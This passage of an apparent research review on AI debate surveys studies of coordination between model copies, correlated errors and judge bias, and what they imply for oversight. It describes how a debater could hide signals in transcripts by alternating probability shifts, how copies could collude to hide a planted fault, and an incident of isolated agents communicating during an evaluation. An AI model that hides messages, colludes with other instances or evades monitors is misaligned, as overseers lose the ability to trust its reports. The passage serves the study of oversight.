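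They also propose a consistency check, which lets Bob challenge Alice's average deviation over the last *W* entries even if no single entry is far enough off to challenge. The judge estimates the true probability of each of these entries and compares the average with Alice's. This exposes constant shifts about $\sqrt{W}$ times smaller than a check on one entry can. In their theorem, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who uses a large enough constant shift wins less than 1% of the time.

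The check requires a lot of work from the judge. To catch a shift of 1/2,400 under the theorem's conditions, the window must contain at least 256 entries. If all of them are human judgments, the check needs about 11 billion human answers with the published constants. A tighter proof might greatly reduce that number.

Alice can also avoid the check by alternating her shifts. She raises the odd-numbered entries and lowers the even-numbered ones to signal "yes", and does the opposite to signal "no". The average deviation over an even number of entries is zero, but the transcript carries just as much information. Holland and colleagues' check addresses only persistent shifts in one direction, and they don't claim that it makes transcripts confidential. They suggest shorter debates, less precise probabilities and tighter limits on who can read the transcript, each of which would need its own analysis.

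## Measurements of coordination between model instances

Two isolated provers that had no chance to agree on answers beforehand may still give the same ones if the same answers seem obvious to both. The economist Thomas Schelling described *focal points*, options that separate parties choose because they stand out. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Copies of one network should coordinate easily this way, since an option that stands out to one copy probably stands out to the others.

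### Matching on a fixed list

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, such as five times of the week. Depending on the task, participants had to pick any option, guess what a partner had chosen, or try to choose the same option as a partner, with both scoring only if they matched.

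The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. A score of 1 means the answers were spread evenly, and with five options, a score of 5 means everyone gave the same answer. The Amsterdam scores were as follows.

| Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
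| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |

People matched much more often when they had a reason to, but the models already agreed without one, and asking them to coordinate increased their agreement only slightly.

On the Nottingham questions, people clearly beat a mixed pool of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models at guessing and coordinating. Models from a single family matched more often than the mixed pool, but the appendix is inconsistent about whether they matched more often than people. Its coordination scores are 2.50 for Llama and 2.18 for people, but its text puts people ahead.

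The models did worst where the obvious answer depends on how people live. When asked to pick the same time of the week as each other, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. Offered money, chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing, people settled on money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71, and their most common choice was chocolate. Models often chose 1979 from a list of 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number. On some questions they took the first option, which fails when each player sees the list in a different order.

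More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option anyway. A short prompt saying that both players were from Nottingham worked better. With it, the models matched at least as often as people did, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the two players' interests partly conflict. For every disc on a board, each player decides which of them should get it. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B played against choices recorded from students, and behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. The model and the student together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. If both players claim every disc, each loses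 about 21 points. Debaters with zero-sum rewards have no joint gains, so the game provides little evidence about whether they would collude.

A final experiment tested how well models predict people's movements, rather than how well they match each other. The models had to predict where on a map a missing hiker would turn up. Over 65 real cases, a hint to consider prominent terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a landmark, the hint reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

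### Matching on open questions

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name, for example, any city, colour or letter, without giving them a list to choose from. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over 12 questions.

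| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies that tried to match each other's answers did so more than twice as often as people, but much of this agreement was present even without an instruction to match. The instruction also changed the models' answers. When they had to name any positive number, about 6% of their answers were 1, and this rose to 79% when they had to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the matching rate by only about two percentage points.

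Copies of a model are much worse than people at making different choices from each other. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time even when the task was to differ. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered agreement on all three tasks, but people were still better at differing. If the engineer asks several copies to look for bugs, they may all start with the same function, so she should tell each copy which part of the program to check.

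### From matching to collusion

In the matching tasks, models are told to coordinate and rewarded for it, so the results can show that a model is able to coordinate, but not that it tends to collude against a judge. A model that matches its copy every time may never use this ability to defend a false claim.

The matching rates give a rough idea of how well provers could improvise. Suppose two copies try to hide a fault in the claims program and must invent details when the engineer questions them separately. If they have a 72% chance of matching on each question, independently of the others, they get through ten questions without a contradiction about 4% of the time. Two different models with a 52% chance do so about 0.1% of the time. The real figures could be much higher, because a question about a program usually has fewer plausible answers than "name a city". The theorems on isolated provers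 cover an even harder case, in which the provers can prepare every answer in advance.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated during a July 2026 evaluation. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of many models running at once, found that coordination rose with the number of copies and fell when different models were mixed.

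A search found no direct test of collusion between trained, opposed debaters. Carro and colleagues note that trained debaters learn to exploit the judge, but debaters can do this purely to beat their opponents. To test for collusion, researchers could plant flaws in a set of programs and question a trained critic alone about each program. They could then check whether the critic fails to mention in debates the flaws it reported when alone.

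### Shared mistakes

Two models can also mislead a judge without a common aim if they make the same mistake. Researchers usually measure shared error only on questions that both models get wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the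 same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The comparison with random choice may overstate how similar the models are, because some wrong options are tempting enough that independent respondents would choose them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. The cause makes little difference to a judge who takes agreement as evidence, since both models are wrong either way.

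Mistakes in the answer key can also create false correlations, because two models that both answer correctly are then counted as making the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

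Newer models still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller models with downloadable weights were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the smaller models barely changed the correlation between the strong models' errors.

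Language models seem to make more similar forecasting errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites other research that puts the typical range for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

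$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that two models give the same answer if each draws it from its own probabilities. The expected value $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that two unrelated models agree if they are right equally often and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one a probability of 80% on average. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 65%. If the two models being compared agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and the maximum is 1.

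Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

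Much of this may be shared error rather than favouritism. A judge that isn't given the correct answers will approve a wrong answer that it also believes. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

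Judges also appear to favor their own model's answers for reasons that accuracy doesn't explain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own model's medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so judges may prefer their own style or choice of evidence.

In a debate between different models, the judge's stylistic preferences may help whichever debater resembles the judge. If both debaters are copies of one network, a preference for that network's style favours neither side.

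Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA rises with accuracy. Their data come from multiple-choice questions and show only a correlation. If the trend continues, a second AI system will catch fewer of the first one's mistakes at the same time as people become less able to catch them.

### Copies compared with mixtures of models

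The usual remedy for shared errors is to combine different models. On the estimation questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation, but their errors are still far from independent. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

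A standard formula turns such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula, ten answers from one model on the estimation questions are worth 1.1 independent answers, and ten answers from different models are worth 1.6.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table lists this panel alongside Hossain and colleagues' panels, though the tasks differ.

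| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Six strong and five weaker models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three judges from different companies were no more independent than three from one company. Mixing strong and weak models made a panel more independent, because they tend to fail on different questions, but it didn't always make the panel more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

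Even unanimous agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose, and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

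An average correlation between pairs of models can also hide the cases that matter most for debate, when every model misses the flaw. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained when the pool contained only one model from each provider.

A judge who relies on two checkers most needs to know how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families hardly changed this rate, even though the errors of such models were less correlated. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them under one method of reading the models' judgments, and 8.4% and 8.9% under another.

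Choosing models more carefully brings a modest improvement. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. They corrected for the responses' length and characters, so the measure reflects the text's structure. Pairs with less structure in common chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the responses' meaning predicted no further reduction. Groups of five models chosen with this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

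Voting also discards correct answers that only a few models give. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that a debate could do better than a vote if the model with the right answer could defend it. A model could hardly do that without knowing why its answer was right, and the 98.4% figure doesn't show how often a model knew. If each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.
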